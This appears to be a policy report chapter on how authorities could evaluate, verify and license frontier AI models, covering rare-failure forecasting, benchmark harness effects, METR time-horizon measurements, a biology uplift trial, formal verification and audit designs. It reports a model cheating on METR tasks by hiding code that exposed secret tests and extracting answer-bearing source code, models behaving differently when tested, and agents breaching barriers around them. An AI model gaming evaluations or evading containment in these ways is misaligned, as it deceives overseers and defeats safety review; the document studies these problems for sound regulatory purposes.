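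Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a record without failures implies about future runs. If a tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees n runs without a failure, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A thousand clean runs are therefore weak evidence about the next thousand, and weaker evidence about the next million. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

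Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He expected standards to omit such measurement for that reason, and warned that a company that merely follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

AI testers have one advantage over the engineers of 1993: copies of a model are easy to run. Ten million copies could complete 10 billion hours of work in about six weeks, but at $50 for eight hours, the test would cost $62.5 billion. So an authority could demand a measured failure rate of one in a thousand for agents, or perhaps one in 100,000 if the developer paid for the extra testing, but nothing close to the aviation standard.

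### Forecasting failures from a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a way to predict failures too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. A model usually answers the same question differently each time, so a question it refuses once still has a small probability of getting a dangerous answer the next time. Testers can measure that probability by asking the question many times, or they can calculate the probability of one particular answer from the probabilities of its tokens. This gives them a usable probability even for a question that produced no dangerous answer in the test.

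The forecast concerns the most dangerous question in a batch. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, to 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then get a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, although the testers asked only 1,000 questions and may never have seen a dangerous answer. In practice, the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

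One test of the method used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across tests of this kind, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, though a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

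A factor of ten is a large error for a legal limit, but an authority could use the method to identify which models need more testing. The method has two weaknesses for central review. The researchers never predicted more than a thousandfold beyond their sample, and they assumed that later questions resemble the test questions, whereas attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

The method also saves less work on agents than on short answers. When the researchers could not calculate a question's probability directly, they asked the question 100 to 500 times. Running 900 agent tasks 100 times each would take 90,000 runs, as many as the deployment that the test is meant to predict, so testers would have fewer tasks to design but would not save any computing.

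### What a low score means

Tests of what a model can do have a different weakness, which is that they depend on elicitation. This is the evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and further training. If the elicitation is poor, the score will be too low, and the evaluator can't tell this from the score alone.

OpenAI's staff ran into the problem with their own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says the model had solved open problems in mathematics, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work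 out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When staff kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the foundation that runs the test later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the newer model in two harnesses. In the standard one, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, Astra scored at most 62.7%, and the run cost $26,098. With OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $18,817. If an authority had set a threshold at 80%, Astra would have been above or below it depending on the harness.

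More reasoning did not make up for the difference. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when the testers turned its reasoning off. In the standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), so testers can't assume that turning up a setting always brings out more ability.

ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because the standard one compares developers on equal terms, while the other measures how well a model works with the features its developer built for it. Scores from the two harnesses can't be meaningfully compared with each other. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. For a safety review, the higher figure for each model is more relevant, because customers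 and attackers will use whatever works best.

An honest score is therefore a lower bound on ability, because someone with better tools, more computing or more patience may get more out of the model. In a third harness, which let Astra run its own code, it wrote programs for each game, including separate ones for getting through a maze, fighting guards and predicting their patrols. Reviewers can raise the lower bound by testing a version without safeguards, with the developer's best tools and the largest budget they can afford. They still need a margin between the measured score and the threshold, because users will keep finding improvements after the review. Changing two settings nearly tripled a score here, so a margin of 10% or 20% would be too small.

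Models can also recognise tests and act differently in them than in ordinary use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote.

### One model with three time horizons

Scores can also be too high. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Its test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

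METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's result depended on how METR treated these attempts.

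| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too low if the model could also have solved the tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Credits the model with work it did not do |

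The middle estimate is nearly useless for a decision because it ranges from 13 hours, which is less than two working days, to 11,400 hours, which is more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a tester who worded them differently might have found a different rate. Each estimate also depends on METR having noticed the cheating.

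METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but a central authority would have weak grounds for approving a model if it relied mainly on the developer's figures. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information. It added that it had not changed any conclusions after OpenAI's review.

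Cheating also complicates reviews of hacking ability. Finding a hole in the test software is a form of hacking, so an attempt that METR counts as a programming failure could be evidence of the ability that a cyber threshold is meant to detect. Reviewers would have to score the same records separately for each danger.

### Faulty questions and worn-out tests

Some errors are in the tests themselves. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software faults, using automatic checks on each repair. OpenAI audited it in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Staff examined 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set. They found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had checks that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models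 had seen some of the problems during training.

Bad checks make a capable model look weaker and familiar problems make it look stronger, but nobody can assume that these two errors cancel out. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Developers and researchers had long been quoting scores on both tests before these corrections. A company that had lost an approval because of such a score would have had a strong case in court, so an authority should have outsiders check its tests before it uses them to refuse anyone.

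Tests also become less useful when models get nearly everything right. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the larger set as "nearly saturated". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* covers a different set of 37 tests, which measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. To get even a rough estimate of its time horizon, the researchers added ten invented results for longer tasks that did not exist.

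Replacing a worn-out test makes comparison with older models harder. When METR (2026) moved to its larger set of tasks, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. To be able to retest older models, an authority could require developers to keep a working copy of every model it has reviewed.

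### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A model's high scores in biology may be weak evidence of what a person can do with its help at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by randomly assigning 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

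The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The researchers registered this measure in advance, so they could not pick a favourable one afterwards.

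Four of the 77 people with AI tools completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

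This is the best public evidence on the subject, and it is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether they would pass a criterion such as "a model must not double a novice's chance of success". The pooled range includes both no effect and more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. With the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

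Elicitation was a problem here too. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of use may not explain the result. But a skilled and determined user might still get more help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

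The trial was also slow. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the results mostly describe older models. Even with instant analysis, eight weeks of laboratory work would not fit into a 30-day review. An authority could instead run a large trial every year or two to learn how scores on quick tests relate to success in a laboratory, then rely on the quick tests between trials. That relationship might change as models improve, particularly if they start to guide people by video or control laboratory robots.

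### Ruling out stated dangers

Supporters of testing can reply that a test only has to rule out the dangers named in the criteria, not show that a model is safe in every respect. Ruling them out is much easier when the model's abilities fall far short of what those dangers would require.

This worked in November 2025, when METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two stated dangers: automating AI research, and rogue replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running outside human control. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than one working day, whereas research projects last weeks or months. The upper figure would have to be too low by a factor of almost 14 for the model to manage two weeks of work. Errors from a poor harness or a few faulty questions matter much less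 with a margin of that size.

METR also relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5, in which it had concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create these dangers. It then checked that the new model was such an improvement, with no important change in its design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. A central authority could similarly clear many updates by approving a range of future changes along with the original model.

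That margin was gone by the following June. METR still judged the same kind of danger unlikely in GPT-5.6 Sol, but its measurement ranged from 5 hours to more than 270 and could not support that conclusion alone. By August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. Reviewers can rule out a stated danger most reliably when a model is far from it, but those models need review least.

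If a developer can't rule out the ability, approval depends on the safeguards, and the authority must again estimate rare failures. It could approve the model in stages. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring how close real queries come to producing a dangerous answer, and use this to forecast how much longer a release can continue at low risk. If the first stage covered a million monitored queries, the forecast could extend to a billion queries and stay within the range they tested. The most popular models receive that many in a day or less, so the developer would have to update the forecast constantly, and the authority would need the power to stop the release as soon as the forecast got worse.

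## Proving safety by mathematics instead of testing

A proof can cover every input, which no practical amount of testing can do. Some computer scientists think there can be no general method for proving advanced AI systems safe, however much computing power is available. Their argument starts from a result about ordinary programs that Alan Turing published in 1936.

### Why no procedure can check every program

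Some programs finish and others run forever. Determining which will happen is called the halting problem, and Turing's result implies that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program would finish if it read its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if H's output is "yes" and stopping if it is "no". When D reads its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. A question that no procedure can answer correctly in every case is called "undecidable".

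Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can always tell which do. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". For any program T and input I, a programmer can write a new program that runs T on I without printing anything and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word only if T finishes, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program prints it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other kinds of behaviour.

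In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied this reasoning to harm. Their new program runs T on I and then runs a routine called HarmHumans. T can't hurt anyone because it has no contact with the outside world, so the combined program is harmful exactly when T finishes. A procedure that could decide whether any given program is harmful would again solve the halting problem. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, in the sense of stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise.

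This means no central authority can have a test that correctly sorts every possible AI system into harmful and harmless, even with faster computers, better staff and a perfect definition of harm. The argument is correct, but its scope is limited.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method of checking safety that works for all programs, including those written specifically to defeat it, but a proof about a particular system may still be possible. For example, a short proof can show that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless by any sensible definition.

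An authority doesn't have to classify every program as safe or unsafe either. It can use a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell", and refuse anything not rated "safe". The halting argument doesn't apply to such a checker, because it may answer "cannot tell". The checker will reject some harmless systems, and one that always answered "cannot tell" would never be wrong but would approve nothing. A checker's value to a regulator depends on how many useful systems it can approve, which Rice's theorem does not determine.

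Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification (proving that a program meets a precise description) works for restricted classes of programs, such as train schedulers. They think verification can't help with a superintelligence, because its programming language could express any program and its input would be the state of the world. But a program written in such a language can still be simple. A language model, for example, performs a predictable number of operations for each token and then stops. An agent that writes and runs its own code is much closer to the machine they had in mind, because it could produce any program.

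*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building AI systems that always stop. A network with a fixed number of layers always stops by design, and developers can limit how many steps an agent takes. If every input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and someone could in principle run the system on each one and check the output, which makes the system's safety decidable.

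The limit on steps has to be a fixed number. A program could read a number n, run T for n steps, and do harm if T has finished by then. This program always stops, but whether it does harm for some n still depends on whether T halts. A fixed limit removes this problem because the program can then read only a limited amount of input.

Even a decidable question may take far too much computation to answer. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a manageable limit. If each step is one floating-point operation, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a model with 100 billion parameters to generate roughly 6 billion thousand-token answers. That many answers would cover every possible four-character prompt.

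Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to check outputs as the system runs. A judging program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock reply, so every output that reaches the user passes the judge, whatever the model does. They concede that the main difficulty is writing a judge that recognises harm. Agents add another difficulty, because a judge that examines one output at a time may approve every step of an attack. Melo and colleagues also stress that a system that always stops is not necessarily safe, only that whether it is safe can be computed.

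### The cost of a proof about one network

A checker that only queries a model must try every input in the worst case. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A practical proof therefore has to use the structure of the inputs or of the network.

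In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied networks built from a simple component called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged (on) and turns negative numbers into zero (off). Once the on or off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is just linear arithmetic, and standard methods can quickly find whether any input breaks a given rule. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states.

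Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. A solution here is an input that makes the network break the rule, so proving that the network obeys the rule means showing that no such input exists. Anyone can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but a method that always found solutions quickly would also lead to quick methods for thousands of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found that the problem is also NP-complete for networks with a single layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplied a step missing from an earlier proof.

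NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 small networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations, but the method considers a ReLU's on and off cases separately only when it has to. It proved that 41 of the networks obey a rule about what to advise when another aircraft is far away and much slower. This took a total of four and a half days and about 1.5 million case splits. The method ran out of time on the other four networks. It also found an input on which a network broke a different rule.

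Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled most questions about these aircraft networks in under three seconds on a modern graphics chip. The tool calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that a range of inputs could produce. If even the worst value is acceptable, the rule holds. If the range is too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again.

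The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved all 18 rules set for that network. A language model with 405 billion parameters is about 2,900 times larger, but size is only part of the difficulty. Each rule for VGG16 applies to only one picture, and requires that certain small changes to its pixels not change the label.

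Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition included two that classify images, each with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The winning tool proved 123 of 200 rules about them, although each rule allowed a pixel's brightness to change by only 1/255 of its full range. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. The people who built the set of rules had removed most of those that fail, so the set would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reported a proof. This matters because eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer in the competition's regular track that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample.

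Theory also suggests that transformers will stay difficult to verify. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any input can make a transformer produce a given kind of output. For idealised transformers, the problem is undecidable. For transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, it is decidable but in some cases NEXPTIME-hard. This is worse than NP-complete, because mathematicians have proved that no method can solve NEXPTIME-hard problems quickly in every case.

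Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In one of the competition's sets, a network trained this way labelled 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the tool could prove that 35% would keep the correct label after small changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that strict limits on how strongly a transformer reacts to changes in its input would remove much of what makes it useful while providing only weak guarantees.

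### Proofs about language models

The competition's closest example to a chatbot safety rule is a set of proofs about two small text classifiers. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects requests for medical advice. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. The builders collected paraphrases of a sentence and drew a box around their points. The tools' task was to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof covers the infinitely many points inside the box, but not paraphrases that fall outside it or mistakes by the language model that produced the numbers.

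*BEAVER* (2025) describes a method for much larger models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. For a given prompt, it finds every answer with a probability above a chosen level and checks whether each one breaks a rule, for instance by leaking private data. The search is finite because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so fewer than a million answers can each have a probability above one in a million. But if a model gives each token it chooses a 90% probability, a 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Nearly all long answers would fall far below any practical level, so the method works best for rules that the first few tokens can break. It also has to start again for every new prompt.

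### Defining harm before proving its absence

All these proofs concern a network's inputs and outputs, but harm happens outside the network. Katz and colleagues could prove that a network never advises a drone to hold its course when another aircraft is close and approaching, but not that the drone avoids a collision, which also depends on how fast it turns and what the other pilot does. They suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of aircraft movement to account for these factors.

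David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general version of that idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. They would make developers responsible for supplying such evidence above certain levels of risk or capability. This suits an authority with few staff, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

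A proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose engineers find a score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and on average never rises from one step to the next. If the score starts at 0.001, the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 0.001, because a greater chance would push the average above its starting value. The proof covers every sequence of events in the world model, including those too rare to appear in testing.

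The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers nothing outside the world model. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits an important route to harm, then even with a proof that the risk within the model is one in a million, the overall risk can only be guaranteed to be below about 1%. Engineers have good models of aircraft and power grids, but nobody has an accurate model of what millions of people will do with a chatbot's answers, and a sentence that helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone planning an attack. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly argued that problems such as epidemics and poverty are too complex for the restrictions that formal verification requires.

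Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for ranges of probabilities, and engineers can monitor whether events still fit it. If they don't, a simpler backup system can take control. This is a good answer for a power grid, where operators can return to a safe state, but not for a model that has already given someone dangerous instructions.

The specification can also be flawed. If a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program's output is always in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. An AI system that writes both a program and its proof might satisfy the wording of a specification in the same way, so people have to check that the specification describes what they want.

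### The British research programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on these ideas in 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that such systems should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which would allow only actions it could verify.

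The programme changed course in late 2025. General-purpose models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple saw much less value in paying a team to train specialised ones. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says the selection process would probably have ended with no successful applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs, according to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

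ARIA now wants to use AI to verify other software, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. An earlier American military research programme showed that this kind of work can succeed. Its verified programs, among them the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real equipment, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have taken a great deal of human labour, and the amount grows quickly with the size of the program.

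AI may reduce that labour. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the best models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in writing formal proofs. A small separate program checks every step and rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to hold in all cases.

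These results support only part of the original idea. They make it more realistic to prove that conventional software is secure, including software that AI systems write, but they don't show that anyone can prove a frontier model safe. Even for software, Ammann said in May 2026 that the programme still had to produce convincing demonstrations before it ends in late 2027. She expects human effort to shift to specifications and assumptions, because a mistake in either would undermine the proof.

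### What a reviewer could ask developers to prove

An authority that required a complete proof of safety would have to refuse every frontier model today. Testing and safety cases will therefore have to support most decisions. But the authority could require proofs of narrower claims.

| Claim | Prospects for a proof | What the proof would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| The software around a model allows only approved connections | Realistic for small, carefully written programs | Routes missing from the world model; faulty hardware; mistakes in installation |
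| A filter treats all inputs in a stated region alike | Possible for small networks | Inputs outside the region |
| No likely answer to a given prompt breaks a precise rule | Research results for models of up to 70 billion parameters | Other prompts; most long answers |
| A frontier model will never help cause a catastrophe | None at present | There is no adequate world model or specification to start from |

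The software in the first row is probably the best place to start. In the incidents of 2026, agents got past the barriers around them, and a rule about permitted connections is much easier to write precisely than a rule against harm. Reviewers could ask for a proof that their own program can check, along with a plain-language list of the proof's assumptions. They could then spend their time looking for routes the proof leaves out, such as a service inside the barrier that passes messages to the internet.

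They would also have to confirm that the proof applies to the software the developer is running. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem whenever one organisation relies on another's proof. A digital fingerprint can show that two copies of a program are identical, but staff may still have connected the program incorrectly. Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations after the company set up its tests wrongly. A verified firewall would not have helped if the same staff had left a connection that bypassed it.

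## Deciding who may approve, audit or stop a model

Tests and proofs will often leave it unclear whether a frontier model is safe enough, so somebody has to decide on incomplete evidence. The law can give that decision to a licensing authority, private auditors, inspectors inside the company, or an official or judge who can suspend a model.

| Design | Who decides, and when | What the reviewer must know | Most likely mistakes |
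|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | An authority, before training or release | What a safe enough model looks like | Delaying or refusing harmless models; approving a danger that nobody thought to test for |
| Private audit | A firm that the government recognises, at regular intervals | Whether the company meets a set standard | Leniency towards a paying client |
| Continuing supervision | Inspectors who work inside the company all year | How the company normally operates | Overlooking whatever the company's own staff overlook |
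| Emergency suspension | An official or judge, once there are signs of danger | Whether this particular model is dangerous | Acting too late, or on a false alarm |

The designs also differ in whether the developer must prove that a model is safe or the government must prove that it is dangerous. This choice will decide many of the hardest cases, because the evidence will often be too weak to prove either. In June, for example, METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol were too uncertain to show whether the model could automate AI research. Whichever side had the burden of proof on that question, OpenAI or the government, would have failed to meet it.

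### Licensing on the model of medicines

Licensing gives the reviewer the most power. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, study how the US Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines and whether the same method would suit frontier AI. The method, which they call approval regulation, combines compulsory tests with a veto over sales.

The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company that needs approval has a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator wants. New drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next product. Frontier AI developers also depend heavily on their newest models, so the same incentive should work on them.

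The method fits AI badly in other ways. A drug is a particular molecule, so officials can combine reports from thousands of patients who took it. Developers and their customers keep changing AI models, so a report about one version may not apply to the next. A customer who builds a product on a model may also affect its safety without having the information needed to test it. A model can also be dangerous before its release. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone could steal and run a model that failed its review. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs as well as for releases.

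Drug regulators also know much more about what can go wrong. Researchers have measured liver damage from medicines for decades, so officials know how to look for it and can estimate how often it will occur. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the dangers of AI, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when financial regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

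Harm from AI may also spread to people who never used the model, including people in other countries. Weak rules in one country could therefore undo much of the protection from strict rules elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell expect common international rules to matter far more for AI than for medicines.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as scientists learned how to run reliable trials. European drug regulators started with weaker standards and moved towards the American ones, although critics of regulation often expect countries to compete by loosening their rules. Carpenter and Ezell would let AI regulation develop in a similar way, using registration, incident reports and better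 tests to learn what a later licensing authority should require. They acknowledge the plan's main weakness, that a severe enough first accident may leave no chance to learn from it.

Even a mature licensing system becomes less effective after approval. One study looked at 85 further trials that companies had promised when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises. An AI authority that approved a model on condition of later monitoring would need to check that the monitoring happened, and would have far less than five years to do so.

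### A list of requirements for each model

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a licensing scheme modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning to exceed a compute threshold would first apply for permission to train. The application would describe the model, the timetable and the abilities the developer expected at each stage, and the regulator would verify the security measures.

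During training, the regulator would list requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one to show that the model met it. After training, the developer would run the experiments while the regulator verified them. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer could use it and which safeguards had to stay in place.

This timing avoids the problem of writing criteria years before a model exists. The regulator would write them after seeing the developer's plans and early results but before the final tests, so neither side could adjust the requirements to fit the final scores. Developers would have less certainty, because they would have spent much of their training budget before learning exactly what they had to show. A regulator might also ask more of one company than of its rival. Publishing each list of criteria,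 without details that would help an attacker, would let other developers compare their treatment and prepare for similar requirements.

Salvador considers the list one of the scheme's major challenges, because it has to be specific enough to test and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready. Another challenge is that a company might use a model internally without permission. He recommends that governments start on deployment conditions, better tests and ways of tracking compute before they introduce licensing.

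Guha and colleagues make the more basic objection that a rule may not match the harm it is meant to prevent. A licence for a general-purpose model has to cover uses nobody has chosen yet, and they consider such standards difficult to define. They suggest that governments might better reduce the risk of biological attacks by controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials.

They also recall the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when a company announced a living cell with a genome made in a laboratory. Some people feared that amateurs would make new diseases and called for restricting access to the science. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics, so a strict licensing law passed in 2010 might have held back useful research for little benefit. But this is one case, and some of the danger from AI is no longer speculative, since AI agents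 have already broken into outside organisations.

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, a risk that Guha and colleagues raise. If meeting the requirements cost $20 million per model, each licence would take 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that licensing works partly because the licensed industry has few firms, which makes them easier to watch. A licensing system for AI might therefore depend on the industry being concentrated, and also make it more concentrated.

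### Private auditors and permanent inspectors

A government with few experts could license auditors to examine the models. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" of this kind. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

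This reduces the number of experts the government needs, but the government still has to state which results it wants, including how much risk is acceptable. Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient private regulator. If the government repeated one in ten audits, chosen at random, a regulator that wrongly passed five models would have a 41% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.9⁵). The threat of losing its licence might deter it, provided the government's own experts could recognise a bad audit. Assigning regulators at random would remove the companies' choice, but it would also weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

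The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September also includes internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The article adds that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to explain.

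Banks have inspectors all year round. Carpenter and Ezell report that American regulators receive hundreds or thousands of figures on each bank every quarter, and they cite more than 60,000 bank examiners. AI would need far fewer. Ten inspectors at each of ten companies would make 100, about as many as the technical staff Britain's AI Security Institute already has.

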